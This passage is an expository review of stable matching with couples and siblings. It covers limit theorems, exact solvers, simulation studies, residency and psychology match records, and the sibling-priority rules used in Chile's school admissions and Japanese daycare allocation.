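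In Japanese daycare markets, about one child in five applies with a sibling, so a theorem that requires such families to become rare as the market grows is of little use. Sun, Yokoyama and Yokoo (2025), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Stable Matching in Large Markets with Siblings*, let the share of these families stay fixed and restrict the daycare centres' priorities instead.

Sun and colleagues' model starts with a reference ranking of all *n* children. Each centre then draws its own ranking, and the probability of drawing one that reverses *j* pairs of children is proportional to φ^*j*. If φ is 0, every centre uses the reference ranking, and if φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. Families have at most a fixed number of children, each child's list has a fixed maximum length, and the number of centres grows at least in proportion to the number of children. They proved that the probability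 of a stable matching approaches 1 if φ is at most a constant multiple of log *n*/*n* and siblings almost always rank next to each other in the reference ranking.

Adjacent ranks help siblings for the same reason they help couples in Khare and Roy's theorem. When all centres share a ranking, a rejection chain only moves down it, so a chain that starts with one sibling can displace another only through a child ranked between them. Sun and colleagues show that the argument still holds when there are small random differences between the centres' rankings.

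Those differences have to be very small. With 3,000 children and φ equal to log *n*/*n*, a centre's ranking reverses about eight of the 4.5 million pairs in the reference ranking. Japanese municipalities give each child a score that applies at every centre, but a centre may adjust the order, for instance to favour a child whose sibling already attends. Moving one child up 200 places reverses 200 pairs, which is practically impossible under the model.

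The assumption about siblings is also strong. The model assumes that the children of a given family are separated with a probability of only 1/*n*^(1+ε), so a large market probably won't contain any separated families. Siblings in Japan typically have the same score, which helps keep them together in the ranking. But if two families have equal scores and the municipality breaks ties child by child, a child from one family can be ranked between the children of the other. Sun and colleagues give an example with no stable matching even though all the centres use the same ranking.

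They also define stability more strictly than Ashlagi and colleagues, by letting a child pass a seat to a sibling. Suppose a family has its older child at centre 2 and its younger child at home. It would prefer the older child at centre 1, which has a free seat, and the younger one at centre 2, which is full and ranks the older child higher. Under the definition used for couples, the younger child can't displace the older one, so the matching is stable. Under the stricter definition, the older child's move frees the seat, so the family and the two centres block the matching.

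*Daycare Matching with Siblings* cites the theorem to support its assumption that a stable matching exists in a market with over a thousand applicant households and the same priorities at every centre. Identical priorities meet the condition on φ exactly, but a limit theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular market of that size has a stable matching.

### Correlated preferences and a single market

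Doctors' preferences are correlated, since a rise in pay in one region makes its hospitals more attractive to everyone. Kojima and colleagues show that their theorem allows for this. If it holds for each possible state of the economy, it also holds when the state is not known in advance, because the overall probability is an average over the states.

The limit on popularity is harder to reconcile with a residency match. It applies to every doctor and every pair of hospitals, so it rules out surgeons who would never apply to a paediatrics programme and doctors who would work in only one part of the country.

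Suppose doctors divide evenly among ten regions and never apply outside their own. Two couples then have a one-in-ten chance of being in the same region, but if they are, each encounter between them is ten times as likely and two encounters are a hundred times as likely. Overall, pairs of couples that can displace each other become about ten times as common. If the number of regions stays at ten, this doesn't change the limit, but the market has to be larger before the theorem is informative. If the market grows by adding regions of a fixed size, the expected number of such pairs grows like *m*²/*n*, and the limit is again about √*n* couples.

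The growth condition raises a different problem, because a single market has no growth rate. The market with 10,000 single doctors and 100 couples fits all three rows of the table, and the theorems give different predictions for each. Ashlagi and colleagues argued that Kojima and colleagues' theorem could not explain the American residency match, which in 2010 had about 16,000 single doctors from American medical schools and about 800 couples, far more than √16,000, or about 126. But the theorem allows any constant *b*, so 800 couples are as consistent with slow growth as with fast growth. In a draft, Ashlagi and colleagues offered their own result as an explanation of the residency match, but the abstract of the published version, *Stability in large matching markets with complementarities* (2014), mentions only the market for psychology interns.

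If doctors marry each other at a steady rate, a match that doubles in size will have about twice as many couples. Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that couples may well be a fixed share of doctors, but reply that with 16,000 doctors it is hard to tell a fixed share from one that shrinks very slowly. But then the data also can't show which of their two theorems applies. If the share is fixed, the probability of failure does not approach zero as the match grows, and the theorem does not establish whether it is one in ten or one in a million.

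## Computer experiments on simulated markets

Researchers have generated thousands of random markets and solved each one exactly to estimate the probability that a market of a given size has no stable matching. The limit theorems do not give this probability. Solving the markets exactly is practical despite Ronn's theorem, because a method that is slow on rare markets can still be fast on nearly all others.

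### How exact solvers work

An exact solver starts from a list of conditions that every stable matching must satisfy. In integer programming, these conditions are inequalities between whole numbers. In *The Hospitals / Residents Problem with Couples*, Biró, Manlove and McBride (2013) built an early model of this kind and ran it on random markets and on data from the Scottish match.

The two-hospital example needs only three variables. Let *x* be 1 if the couple works at *h*₁ and *h*₂, *y* be 1 if *s* works at *h*₁, and *z* be 1 if *s* works at *h*₂. Each is 0 otherwise.

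| Condition | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| *x* + *y* ≤ 1 | *h*₁ has one place |
| *x* + *z* ≤ 1 | *h*₂ has one place |
| *y* + *z* ≤ 1 | *s* can take only one job |
| *x* + *y* ≥ 1 | Only *c*₁ can keep *s* out of *h*₁, which is the first choice of *s* |
| *y* + *z* ≥ 1 | *h*₂ ranks *s* first, so *s* always has a job |
| *x* + *z* ≥ 1 | Only *s*, by working at *h*₂, can keep the couple out of its two jobs |

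Together, the conditions make each of the three sums exactly 1. Adding the sums gives 2(*x* + *y* + *z*) = 3, which is impossible in whole numbers, so there is no stable matching. The only fractional solution sets each variable to ½, and this is the solution that Nguyen and Vohra's method rounds.

In a larger market, the model has a condition for every single doctor *i* and every hospital *h* on that doctor's list:

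*k*ₕ(1 − *A*) ≤ *B*.

Here *k*ₕ is the hospital's capacity, *A* is 1 if doctor *i* has a place at *h* or somewhere better and 0 otherwise, and *B* is the number of doctors at *h* whom the hospital ranks at least as high as *i*. If *A* is 0, the hospital must be full of such doctors. If a couple would prefer a different pair of hospitals, at least one hospital in that pair must be full of doctors it prefers to the partner applying there, and an extra variable records which one.

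The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 in turn as separate branches, and repeats this within each branch. It drops a branch once no values, even fractional ones, can satisfy the conditions there. If it drops every branch, no stable matching exists.

A satisfiability solver works with statements that are true or false. In the example, if the couple has both jobs, *s* has none, although *h*₂ would take *s*. If the couple doesn't have both jobs, *s* has to be at *h*₁ and *h*₂ at once. Both cases lead to a contradiction, which again proves that no stable matching exists. Drummond, Perrault and Bacchus (2015), in *SAT is an Effective and Complete Method for Solving Stable Matching Problems*, extended this approach to large markets by adding variables that count how many doctors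 each hospital has already taken from the top of its list.

The Roth-Peranson algorithm is a heuristic that may loop even when a stable matching exists, so it can't prove that none exists.

How researchers write the conditions greatly affects speed. In *Stability in the Hospitals / Residents problem with Couples and Ties*, Delorme, García and colleagues (2021) tested a basic model on 30 markets with 375 doctors each, and it solved three within the one-hour limit per market. After they removed impossible placements in advance and added running counts much like those in the satisfiability method, it solved all 30, taking an average of 11 seconds each. Wu and colleagues later used a laptop to solve 500 markets with up to 30,000 doctors, with a ten-minute limit for each. They found a stable matching in 458 and proved that the other 42 had none.

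### How often heuristics miss a stable matching

Biró, Irving and Schlotter tested several heuristics in *Stable Matching with Couples* (2011), using markets of 500 doctors and 50 hospitals that had 500 places in total. Each doctor listed six hospitals, and all hospitals ranked the doctors by the same scores. They used 1,000 markets for each number of couples. Wu and colleagues reprint the results and add exact solutions.

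| Couples | Doctors in couples | Markets with a stable matching | Found by the best heuristic | Found by a Roth-Peranson variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4.8% | 975 | 976 | 952 |
| 50 | 20% | 911 | 911 | 701 |
| 100 | 40% | 821 | 815 | 395 |
| 150 | 60% | 755 | 716 | 170 |
| 200 | 80% | 695 | 414 | 41 |
| 250 | 100% | 647 | 15 | 3 |

In the first row, the best heuristic appears to find one more stable matching than exists. The archived files do not include the couples' joint lists, so Wu and colleagues rebuilt them, and a few of their markets probably differ from the originals. The time limits also differed, with five seconds for the Roth-Peranson variant, 50 seconds for the other heuristics and ten minutes for the exact solver.

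Even so, most of the failures in the lower rows occurred because the heuristics missed a stable matching that existed. When every doctor belonged to a couple, nearly two-thirds of the markets had a stable matching, but the Roth-Peranson variant found one in only 3 of the 1,000 markets. A method based on Scarf's lemma, which succeeds when the fractional solution happens to be in whole numbers, found stable matchings in 158 of them.

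Drummond and colleagues varied the size of the market and kept the share of doctors in couples between about 14% and 20%. They used a preference model from Kojima and colleagues in which every hospital is equally popular and couples look for jobs in the same region. There were as many hospitals as single doctors, and each hospital had one place, so there were fewer places than doctors. They also tested a second heuristic from Kojima and colleagues, which processes all the couples together instead of one at a time. Each row of the table covers 50 markets.

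| Single doctors | Couples | Stable matching exists | Found by Kojima and colleagues' heuristic | Found by Roth-Peranson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 20 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 88% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 90% | 88% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 92% | 90% | 62% |

In the largest of these markets, the Roth-Peranson algorithm missed about a third of the stable matchings. Kojima and colleagues' heuristic missed very few and took about a second. It did worse when hospitals had five to nine places each. Of those markets with 5,000 single doctors, 96% had a stable matching and the heuristic found one in 74%. It also failed when couples were common. Of the markets where each hospital had one place and half of the 24,000 doctors belonged to couples, 56% had a stable matching, and the heuristic found none of them.

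These failure rates are much lower when couples are as rare as in the American match. Perrault, Drummond and Bacchus (2018), in *Exploring Strategy-Proofness, Uniqueness, and Pareto Optimality for the Stable Matching Problem*, counted how often the Roth-Peranson algorithm ran out of time in markets that had a stable matching. It never did with 1% of doctors in couples, but it did in 0.75% of cases with 5% in couples, 6% with 10% and 36% with 20%. They implemented the algorithm themselves from Roth and Peranson's 1999 description, so a clearinghouse's version, with its own loop detector, might do better.

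### Market size and the share of couples

Perrault and colleagues also examined whether stable matchings become more common as markets grow. They simulated markets with 200 to 20,000 doctors and an equal number of hospitals with one place each. Stable matchings became less common as the share of couples rose, but for any given share, market size made little difference. This agrees with Ashlagi and colleagues' theorem that the probability of having no stable matching doesn't vanish as markets grow if couples are a fixed share of doctors. However, their proof guarantees only a minute probability, whereas more than a tenth of all the simulated markets had no stable matching.

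How often simulated markets have no stable matching depends on how researchers generate them, even when the share of couples is the same. With about 5% of doctors in couples, 2.2% of Wu and colleagues' markets with 100 doctors had no stable matching, compared with 8.4% of the 500 markets in their test of larger sizes. The larger markets had longer lists, and a fifth of them had fewer places than doctors. An annual match would have no stable matching about once every 46 years at the lower rate and about once every 12 years at the higher rate.

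Making some hospitals more popular than others had little effect on how often a stable matching existed in one comparison. In *Strategy-Proofness in the Stable Matching Problem with Couples*, Perrault and colleagues used two models, both with five regions and couples who would accept only pairs of hospitals in the same region. In one, all hospitals were equally popular. The other imitated the Scottish scheme, with the most popular hospital five times as popular as the least. In both models, almost every market had a stable matching when 5% of doctors belonged to couples, but fewer than 40% of markets had one when half of the doctors did.

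The definition of stability can matter much more when partners want to share a hospital. Suppose a hospital with two places has only three applicants: a couple ranked 1 and 3, who will accept no other hospital, and a single doctor ranked 2. McDermid and Manlove's definition lets the couple displace doctor 2, who can then displace doctor 3. Doctor 1 leaves with doctor 3, and the couple can then displace doctor 2 again, so no matching is stable. Under Kojima and colleagues' definition, the matching with doctor 2 alone is stable.

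Wu and colleagues solved 30 of Delorme and colleagues' markets with 750 doctors. In these markets, every couple insisted on sharing a hospital and all hospitals used the same ranking. All 30 had a stable matching under Kojima and colleagues' definition of stability, but none did under McDermid and Manlove's.

Delorme and colleagues' other markets had 750, 1,500 or 7,500 doctors, with 20% in couples and ten hospitals on each doctor's list. Their experiments compared exact models with one another, so they did not measure how often the Roth-Peranson algorithm succeeds. Wu and colleagues examined 180 of these markets in which couples could combine hospitals freely and hospitals' rankings had no ties. They found 14 with no stable matching, seven of which had a common ranking.

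### Repairing 12,830 markets

Wu and colleagues ran their largest experiment to find out how many places a clearinghouse would have to add or move when no stable matching exists. They generated 84,000 markets with 100 doctors and ten hospitals each, and added the 12,000 markets with 500 doctors each from Biró, Irving and Schlotter's archive, including 1,000 without couples.

In the smaller markets, each doctor listed six hospitals at random. Any two different hospitals had a 75% chance of being compatible, which could mean being close enough for partners to share a home. Couples listed only compatible pairs and accepted either two jobs or none. Wu and colleagues then changed one feature at a time while keeping the doctors' individual lists the same.

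The proportion of markets with no stable matching rose from 2.2% when 5% of doctors belonged to couples to 21.6% when all of them did. With as many places as doctors, the proportion was 13.1% if all hospitals shared a ranking of doctors and 3.2% if each had its own. This fourfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were 24,000 markets of each kind, but it doesn't appear in Delorme and colleagues' larger markets, where each kind had seven failures. A shared ranking helps in Khare and Roy's theorem because partners rank next to each other. In the simulations, partners' ranks were unrelated, so many single doctors could rank between them.

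How couples ranked their pairs mattered less. The proportion was 9.3% when couples ranked pairs at random and 7.0% when they ranked them by the sum of the two partners' individual ranks.

The number of places had a less predictable effect. With 100 doctors, a shared ranking and couples who added up their ranks, 18.6% of markets had no stable matching when there were 90 places, 23.4% when there were 95 and 10.9% when there were 100. Going from 90 places to 95 created a stable matching in 1,587 markets but eliminated all stable matchings in 2,166 others. A clearinghouse therefore can't assume that any extra place will help, and has to calculate where to add one.

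When the solver chose the hospitals, very few changes were enough.

| | Markets with 100 doctors | Markets with 500 doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 84,000 | 12,000 |
| No stable matching | 10,640 | 2,190 |
| Repaired by adding one place | 10,276 | 2,096 |
| Needed two extra places | 363 | 93 |
| Needed three extra places | 1 | 1 |

Adding places, with no hospital gaining more than one, created a stable matching in all 12,830 markets that had none. One added place was enough in 96.4% of them. Moving places between hospitals, with no hospital gaining or losing more than one, worked in all but 19 markets. Moving a single place was always enough when there were as many places as doctors. The 19 exceptions all had fewer places than doctors, and Wu and colleagues could create stable matchings in them by letting hospitals gain or lose two places, without changing the total number of places.

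The capacity theorems don't guarantee these results. The theorem on adding at most one place at each hospital doesn't cover the simulated couples, because they rejected about a quarter of the combinations of different hospitals on their individual lists. The experiment produced no counterexample for such couples, but random markets are unlikely to produce one.

The repairs also depend on the definition of stability. The tests on all 96,000 markets used Biró, Irving and Schlotter's definition, under which a hospital judges a couple who both apply to it by the weaker member. In a separate test on 90 of Delorme and colleagues' markets, six had no stable matching under this definition, and each needed one extra place. Under McDermid and Manlove's definition, 36 had none, and they needed about five extra places on average and as many as ten. Most of these 36 were markets in which couples insisted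 on sharing a hospital.

Extra places can be useful even when a stable matching already exists. In the 9,810 markets with 500 doctors where one existed, allowing one extra place increased the largest number of doctors a stable matching could place by 1.9 on average. One extra place could help more than one doctor because a different matching became stable, which sometimes filled empty places at other hospitals. The tenth extra place added about 0.7 doctors.

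### Accepting some instability

A clearinghouse that can't change capacities could instead look for a matching with as few blocking coalitions as possible. Researchers usually call these coalitions blocking pairs, and count a couple and its two hospitals as one pair. In *"Almost-stable" matchings in the Hospitals / Residents problem with Couples*, Manlove, McBride and Trimble (2016) used exact solvers to find such matchings in 28,000 random markets. The best matching usually had at most one blocking pair and never more than two. None of these markets came close to the worst cases in the hardness proofs.

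In the two-hospital example, three of the four matchings that the couple would accept have a single blocking pair. One leaves *s* without a job. The other two leave the couple without jobs, with *s* at *h*₁ in one and at *h*₂ in the other. Counting blocking pairs therefore doesn't help the clearinghouse choose among these three.

Bertsimas and Gao (2025), in *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?*, propose accepting far more instability, even when a stable matching exists, to place more couples together. They simulated a residency match with 92 hospitals and 16,255 doctors, including 1,000 couples. Deferred acceptance with everyone treated as single placed 549 couples at the same hospital. Allowing 5% of all possible doctor-hospital pairs to be blocking pairs raised this to nearly 600, and allowing 10% raised it to about 670.

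Their method runs deferred acceptance, then calculates a cost for each possible placement such that the deferred acceptance matching has the lowest total cost. It then looks for a low-cost matching that puts a required number of couples together, while favouring placements that doctors and hospitals rank highly. The method is approximate because an exact model of a market this size would need about 100 million constraints. They could also run an exact model on a school problem with 200 pupils and seven schools. For the same reduction in travel distance, the approximation produced at most one percentage point more blocking pairs than the exact model.

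The argument for relaxing stability is that people also want other things from a match. In the simulation, the overall distribution of the choices doctors received changed little, so accommodating the additional couples did not leave many more doctors with their last choices. A blocking pair also harms the match only if the doctor and the hospital find each other and act on it. Bertsimas and Gao conclude that some relaxation is desirable in many settings.

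Placing more couples together creates many blocking pairs, though. In their school experiment, with equal numbers of applicants and schools, the lists contained 95,076 possible pairs. If the residency lists were about as long, 5% would be roughly 4,750 blocking pairs, compared with about 50 more couples at the same hospital. Some of these pairs would be harmless. The method counts each doctor's preferences separately, so a doctor who turns down a better job to stay with a partner can count as part of a blocking pair, even though neither partner wants to leave. But other doctors would lose places to people whom the hospitals rank lower, which would give those doctors and the hospitals a reason to make arrangements outside the match. Roth's evidence from the British regions suggests that clearinghouses that give people such reasons often fail.

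The comparison with deferred acceptance also overstates the gain a real clearinghouse could expect. It treats partners as single doctors, who can't ask to be together, whereas couples in the American match can rank pairs of positions at the same hospital first on their joint list. The simulation also assumes that both partners find the same hospitals acceptable, and it counts them as together only if they share a hospital. Many real couples would be satisfied with two hospitals in one city, and the experiment does not measure how many more of them the method would help.

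The trade is easier to defend in school admissions, because a district can stop a school from admitting pupils outside the official procedure. It may also require giving up less stability there. In Bertsimas and Gao's simulation of Boston's schools, allowing 3% of possible pairs to be blocking pairs cut the average distance pupils travelled by 10%. With 5% blocking pairs, the reduction ranged from 3% to 20% depending on families' preferences, and it was smallest when families already ranked nearby schools highly.

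## What residency match records show about couples

In simulated markets where about 5% of doctors belonged to couples, between 2% and 8% of the markets had no stable matching. Real matches seem to have this problem less often. A stable matching can still leave partners without jobs or a thousand miles apart, so stability doesn't measure how well couples do.

### Forty years of American matches

According to Csáji and colleagues, the American residency match has produced a stable matching every year since 1983, when couples could first rank pairs of positions. Wu and colleagues' simulations gave two rates at which markets with this share of couples have no stable matching, 2.2% and 8.4%. If the rate were 2.2% each year, the probability of forty years without a failure would be about 41%. At 8.4%, it would be about 3%. The record therefore fits the lower rate much better than the higher one.

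Csáji and colleagues give no figures for the small capacity changes that the match may sometimes have needed. If the clearinghouse had to add a place to reach a stable matching, no stable matching existed at the original capacities, and that year should count as a failure.

Other changes in capacity are routine. In 1995, the number of places rose from 22,806 to 22,830 while the algorithm was running. Roth and Peranson explain that such changes came mainly from programmes that had arranged in advance for their unfilled places to pass to other programmes. Sometimes one unfilled place created an opening at two programmes, which raised the total.

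In other clearinghouses, the algorithm has occasionally failed to find a stable matching. Peranson, whose company runs many of them, told Kojima and colleagues that this had happened only a few times in a decade across several dozen annual markets. With 40 markets a year, four failures in ten years would be a rate of 1%. Some of the markets where the algorithm failed may have had a stable matching that it missed.

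### Reruns of old lists

Roth and Peranson also provide evidence of how much couples disturb a real match. They ran the old and new American algorithms on the lists from five years, and neither algorithm failed in any year.

| Year | Applicants with lists | Applicants in couples | Placed differently by the new algorithm | Better off | Worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | 20,071 | 694 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
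| 1993 | 20,916 | 854 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 892 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 998 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 1,008 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Of the 91 applicants whose placement changed, 52 moved up or down their lists by a single place. One applicant lost a job in 1987 and one gained a job in 1996. The rural hospitals theorem rules out both changes in a market of single applicants, so couples and other links between positions had an effect, though a tiny one.

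Those links also explain how some applicants could do worse under an algorithm designed to favour them. An applicant who moves up to a first choice may need a separate first-year training post. Taking that post can displace someone else, who then displaces another applicant.

Changing the algorithm would have affected 4 of 883 applicants over five years in the thoracic surgery match, which had no couples or other links. The two algorithms therefore give similar results even without couples, and Roth and Peranson attribute this to the limited number of interviews. In simulated markets of single applicants with random preferences, they compared the matchings produced when applicants propose and when programmes propose. More than 90% of applicants got a different place when 1,000 applicants each ranked every programme, but fewer than 0.1% did when more than 10,000 applicants each ranked 15 programmes.

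Roth and Peranson also estimated how many applicants could have gained by shortening their lists. They cut every list just above the programme where the applicant had matched and ran the algorithm again. They then restored the full lists of applicants who did no better, and repeated the process until the group with shortened lists stopped shrinking. Under the new algorithm, at most nine applicants could have gained in 1996, two in each of 1994 and 1995, and none in 1987 or 1993. To gain, these applicants would have needed to know a great deal about other people's lists.

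### Nine years of psychology internships

The American clearinghouse for psychology internships gave Kojima and colleagues the lists that applicants and programmes submitted from 1999 to 2007. An average year had 3,010 single applicants, 19 couples and 2,721 places at 1,094 programmes. The researchers used a variant of the Roth-Peranson algorithm and found a stable matching for each of the nine years.

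Only about 1% of these applicants belonged to couples, so the absence of failures is weak evidence about a market where the share is 5%. But couples did compete with each other or with single applicants for the same positions. Kojima and colleagues also tried a simpler algorithm, which fails if anyone displaces a member of a couple. They ran it on each year's data with 1,000 different orders of entry for the couples. It failed in about half of the orders in 2004 and in every order in 2000, 2006 and 2007. In those last three years, finding a stable matching required an algorithm that could move couples after placing them.

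Kojima and colleagues also compared each year's stable matching with the one single applicants would have had without couples. On average, 63 single applicants a year, or 2%, got a lower choice because of the couples, about three for each couple. Some of this is ordinary competition, since adding 38 single applicants instead of the couples would also have pushed some people down their lists. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of linking two applications.

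Their main theorem could explain why there were no failures, since couples were rare and applicants' lists were short. Single applicants ranked between seven and eight programmes on average, less than 1% of those available. First choices were also spread widely, with the most popular programme receiving only 0.8% of them.

### Stable according to the lists

All these results concern the lists people submitted. Roth and Peranson report that the American match had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s. Early in that period, couples couldn't yet rank pairs of positions, so a matching could be stable according to the lists even if a couple and two hospitals would all have preferred a different arrangement.

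Couples can now rank pairs of programmes, but the lists still cover only a small part of the market, because applicants and programmes generally rank each other only after an interview. A couple may have turned down an interview in Denver because only one partner was invited there. If programmes there would have wanted both partners, the couple and the programmes might all have been better off with a match in Denver, but the lists don't show this.

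Applicants may also misreport their preferences over the programmes they rank. Kojima and colleagues think this is probably uncommon, because the psychology clearinghouse repeatedly tells applicants to be truthful and because misreporting is unlikely to help in a large market. Roth and Peranson estimate that very few applicants in the residency match could have gained by shortening their lists, which supports this view.

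The programmes' lists are also incomplete because they rank individuals, not groups. Kojima and colleagues had to assume how a programme would compare groups, such as its first and fourth choices with its second and third. They assumed that it would prefer the group containing its first choice. A programme with different preferences might have had reason to object to a matching they classified as stable.

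### How many people in couples get jobs

The NRMP reports that couples had a 93.0% match rate in 2026. The 1,258 couples accounted for 2,516 (5.2%) of the 48,050 applicants who submitted lists. Roth and Peranson's data allow the same calculation for earlier years.

| Year | Share of applicants who were in couples | Match rate for people in couples | Match rate for all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
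| 1987 | 3.5% | 93.1% | 80.3% |
| 1993 | 4.1% | 93.0% | 82.3% |
| 1994 | 4.0% | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| 1995 | 4.4% | 90.1% | 79.2% |
| 1996 | 4.1% | 90.5% | 74.0% |
| 2026 | 5.2% | 93.0% | 79.8% |

The 2026 rate for all applicants covers only first-year positions, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026) explains that the match rate for couples counts people, so a couple adds two successes if both partners match and one if only one does. A rate of 93.0% means that about 176 of the 2,516 people did not match. They could belong to anywhere from 88 couples, if neither partner matched, to 176 couples, if only one partner did. The share of couples in which both partners matched could therefore be anywhere from 86% to 93%.

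One partner can match alone only if the couple listed that outcome with a "No Match" line, so this differs from an ordinary failure to match.

Couples match at a much higher rate than the average applicant, mainly because most people in couples are final-year students at American medical schools, who match at higher rates than foreign-trained applicants. In 2026, the match rate was 93.5% for final-year students at American schools awarding the MD degree and 93.2% for those at osteopathic schools, compared with 70.0% for American citizens who trained abroad and 56.4% for other foreign-trained applicants. American final-year students made up about 69% of couples, according to *Calming Troubled Waters*, a review of how residency programmes offer interviews, and they matched at about the same rate as classmates who applied alone.

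Linking applications could hurt couples' chances even if they match at similar rates to other applicants. Couples who expect linking to hurt their chances may apply separately, and they then don't appear in the couples' statistics. Those who do link may also apply more widely. To measure the effect of linking, we would need to know how the same people would have done on their own, or at least compare applicants with similar records, specialties and numbers of interviews.

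Couples can't use the NRMP's procedure for couples if one partner is applying in ophthalmology or urology, which run their own matches on an earlier timetable (*Navigating the Ophthalmology & Urology Match with a Significant Other*, 2022). A urologist and a paediatrician who are partners have the same problem as Dana and Eli, but the NRMP doesn't count them as a couple in its figures.

### How far apart partners end up

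In a match rate, a couple counts as a complete success even if their two jobs are at opposite ends of the country. *Calming Troubled Waters* notes that some people question whether the rate of over 90% is a good guide to how couples do in practice.

APPIC, the association of internship centres that runs the psychology internship match, publishes how far apart partners are placed. Keilin (2026) reports in *2026 APPIC Match* that 16 couples took part in the 2026 main round and that all 32 people got internships.

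| Distance between partners' cities | Couples |
| --- | --- |
| Same city | 4 |
| Different cities less than 50 miles apart | 4 |
| 50 to 150 miles | 0 |
| 150 to 500 miles | 3 |
| 500 to 1,000 miles | 2 |
| Over 1,000 miles | 3 |

Both partners matched in all 16 couples, but half of the couples got internships at least 150 miles apart. In three couples, both partners went to the same site. In a sample this small, a few different results would change the proportions considerably. The figures also may not apply to doctors, because psychology internships are much scarcer than residencies in most cities.

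Keilin warns against assuming that the distant placements came from low on couples' lists. Some couples may have ranked programmes thousands of miles apart highly, perhaps because both internships were excellent and would last only a year. Older data from Kojima and colleagues show that couples do list distant pairs. On average, 73% of the pairs on a couple's list were in the same region, counting Canada as one region and grouping American postcodes by their first digit. This share ranged from 30% to 100% across couples.

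The position of a pair on a couple's list is also hard to interpret. In 2026, one couple got its first choice, three got their fourth, five got their ninth, and the other seven got pairs between 11th and 50th. Of the individual applicants who matched, 81% got one of their top three choices. But if each partner has three favourite programmes, those make nine possible pairs, so a couple could get its ninth choice with each partner at one of their three favourites. Seven of the 16 couples listed more than 100 pairs.

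*Calming Troubled Waters* and the NRMP's match rates do not show how often doctor couples live together. *Improving Residency Matching Through Computational Optimization* reports that 40% of couples are placed in the same city under deferred acceptance, but this figure comes from a simulation, not from match records.

### What couples and programmes do before the match

Linking adds to couples' burden before they submit their lists, because many advisers tell them to apply to more programmes than other applicants. *Advising special population emergency medicine residency applicants* (Pelletier-Bui, Schrepel and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 104 people who run residency programmes or student placements in emergency medicine. Half of those who advised students recommended that applicants in couples apply to more than 40 programmes. Only 9% recommended that many for an average applicant,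 and the most common recommendation for that group was 21 to 30.

More applications mean higher fees and, if successful, more interviews in the same few months. Partners also need interviews in the same places, and *Calming Troubled Waters* describes coordinating these as an additional source of emotional and financial strain. Programmes often help. In the survey by Pelletier-Bui and colleagues, 80% of respondents said they tried to coordinate interview dates for couples, and 76% said they would contact the director of the partner's programme. If both partners wanted to train in emergency medicine, 88% said their programme would consider taking them both.

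44% had moved an applicant up or down their ranking because the applicant's partner was applying to another programme. The survey doesn't separate moves up from moves down. A programme might move someone up as a favour to a colleague who wanted the partner, or down because the couple seemed likely to go elsewhere. Either way, models that treat a hospital's ranking as a judgement of each doctor alone leave out the partner's influence. A clearinghouse uses the adjusted ranking, so a matching can be stable according to the lists even if a programme ranked a doctor lower than it would have had she applied alone.

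The respondents were volunteers from email lists whose exact membership is unknown, and those interested in couples may have been more likely to reply. They answered in the winter of 2017–18 and represent a single specialty, in which many hospitals have programmes large enough to take both partners.

*Sending a Signal* examines match results instead of reported practices, using data on 640 internal medicine applicants. It adjusts for factors such as sex, regional preferences and whether the applicant had told the programme of a special interest in it. The odds of matching at the programme were 0.29 times as high for applicants in couples as for others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.97. The effect could therefore be anything from very large to almost nothing.

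Couples could have lower odds of matching at one programme even if it treated them fairly, because an applicant who would happily go there alone may match elsewhere if her partner can't get a job nearby. The odds ratio was 0.72 (interval 0.43 to 1.18) for matching somewhere in the same broad region, and 0.95 (interval 0.56 to 1.60) for matching within a smaller four-state area. Neither result is clear evidence of a difference. We would expect these results if couples often gave up a particular programme but still found jobs in the same part of the country, though the study is too small to establish that they did.

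## Sibling rules in use in Chile and Japan

Many school systems favour a child whose brother or sister already attends the school. In Chile's 2018 admission round, 24% of applicants had this priority at a school on their list (Correa, Epstein and colleagues, *School Choice in Chile*, 2022). The rule suits parents who enrol one child at a time. In Koriyama, a Japanese city of about 328,000 people, 94% of daycare applicants with a sibling already enrolled put the sibling's centre first, and 63% listed no other centre, according to *Daycare Matching with Siblings*.

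The rule does not help siblings who apply together, since neither has a place yet. In Koriyama's 2025 round, 19.5% of applicants were applying together with a sibling, and 14.8% had a sibling already enrolled.

A clearinghouse could grant sibling priority as soon as the algorithm gives one sibling a place, but places are provisional while deferred acceptance is running. If an older sister later lost her place, her brother would lose his priority too, perhaps after another child had already lost a place because of it.

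### Chile's family application

Chile gets round this by making the older child's place final before it considers the younger one. Its School Inclusion Law of 2015 stopped publicly subsidised schools from choosing their pupils. When a school has too few seats, the law gives priority first to siblings, then to children of staff, then to former pupils. The law doesn't require the clearinghouse to place siblings together, but Correa and colleagues and the education ministry made this one of their main aims because the law gives no priority to children who live nearby and Chile has almost no public school transport.

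Parents submit a separate list for each child instead of ranking combinations of schools. A family with three children and three schools would have 27 combinations to rank. Parents can also make a family application, in which case the clearinghouse puts keeping the children together ahead of each child's own ranking.

The clearinghouse runs deferred acceptance one grade at a time, from 12th grade down to pre-kindergarten. After each grade, it updates the priorities so that a child whose older sibling has just won a place at a school gets sibling priority there. If the parents made a family application and the school is on the younger child's list, the clearinghouse also moves it to the top of that list. When two older siblings have places at different schools, it moves both schools to the top, in the order the younger child ranked them.

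A lottery breaks ties within a priority group, and the law requires each school to hold its own. The school first draws an order of families and then an order of the children within each family. Siblings applying to different grades therefore share their family's place in that school's lottery order.

Correa and colleagues prove that this procedure gives a stable matching if families have "higher-first" preferences. Such a family cares most about getting its oldest child into the best possible school, and then about the younger children joining her. They defend this assumption by arguing that a pupil's secondary school is closely linked to results in the national university entrance exams, while younger children depend more on their parents and siblings to get to school.

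Some parents would send their older child to her second-choice school if her brother could go there too, but they cannot say so on the form. They can only omit from her list any school where he is unlikely to get in, and she may then miss out on a place at a school they like.

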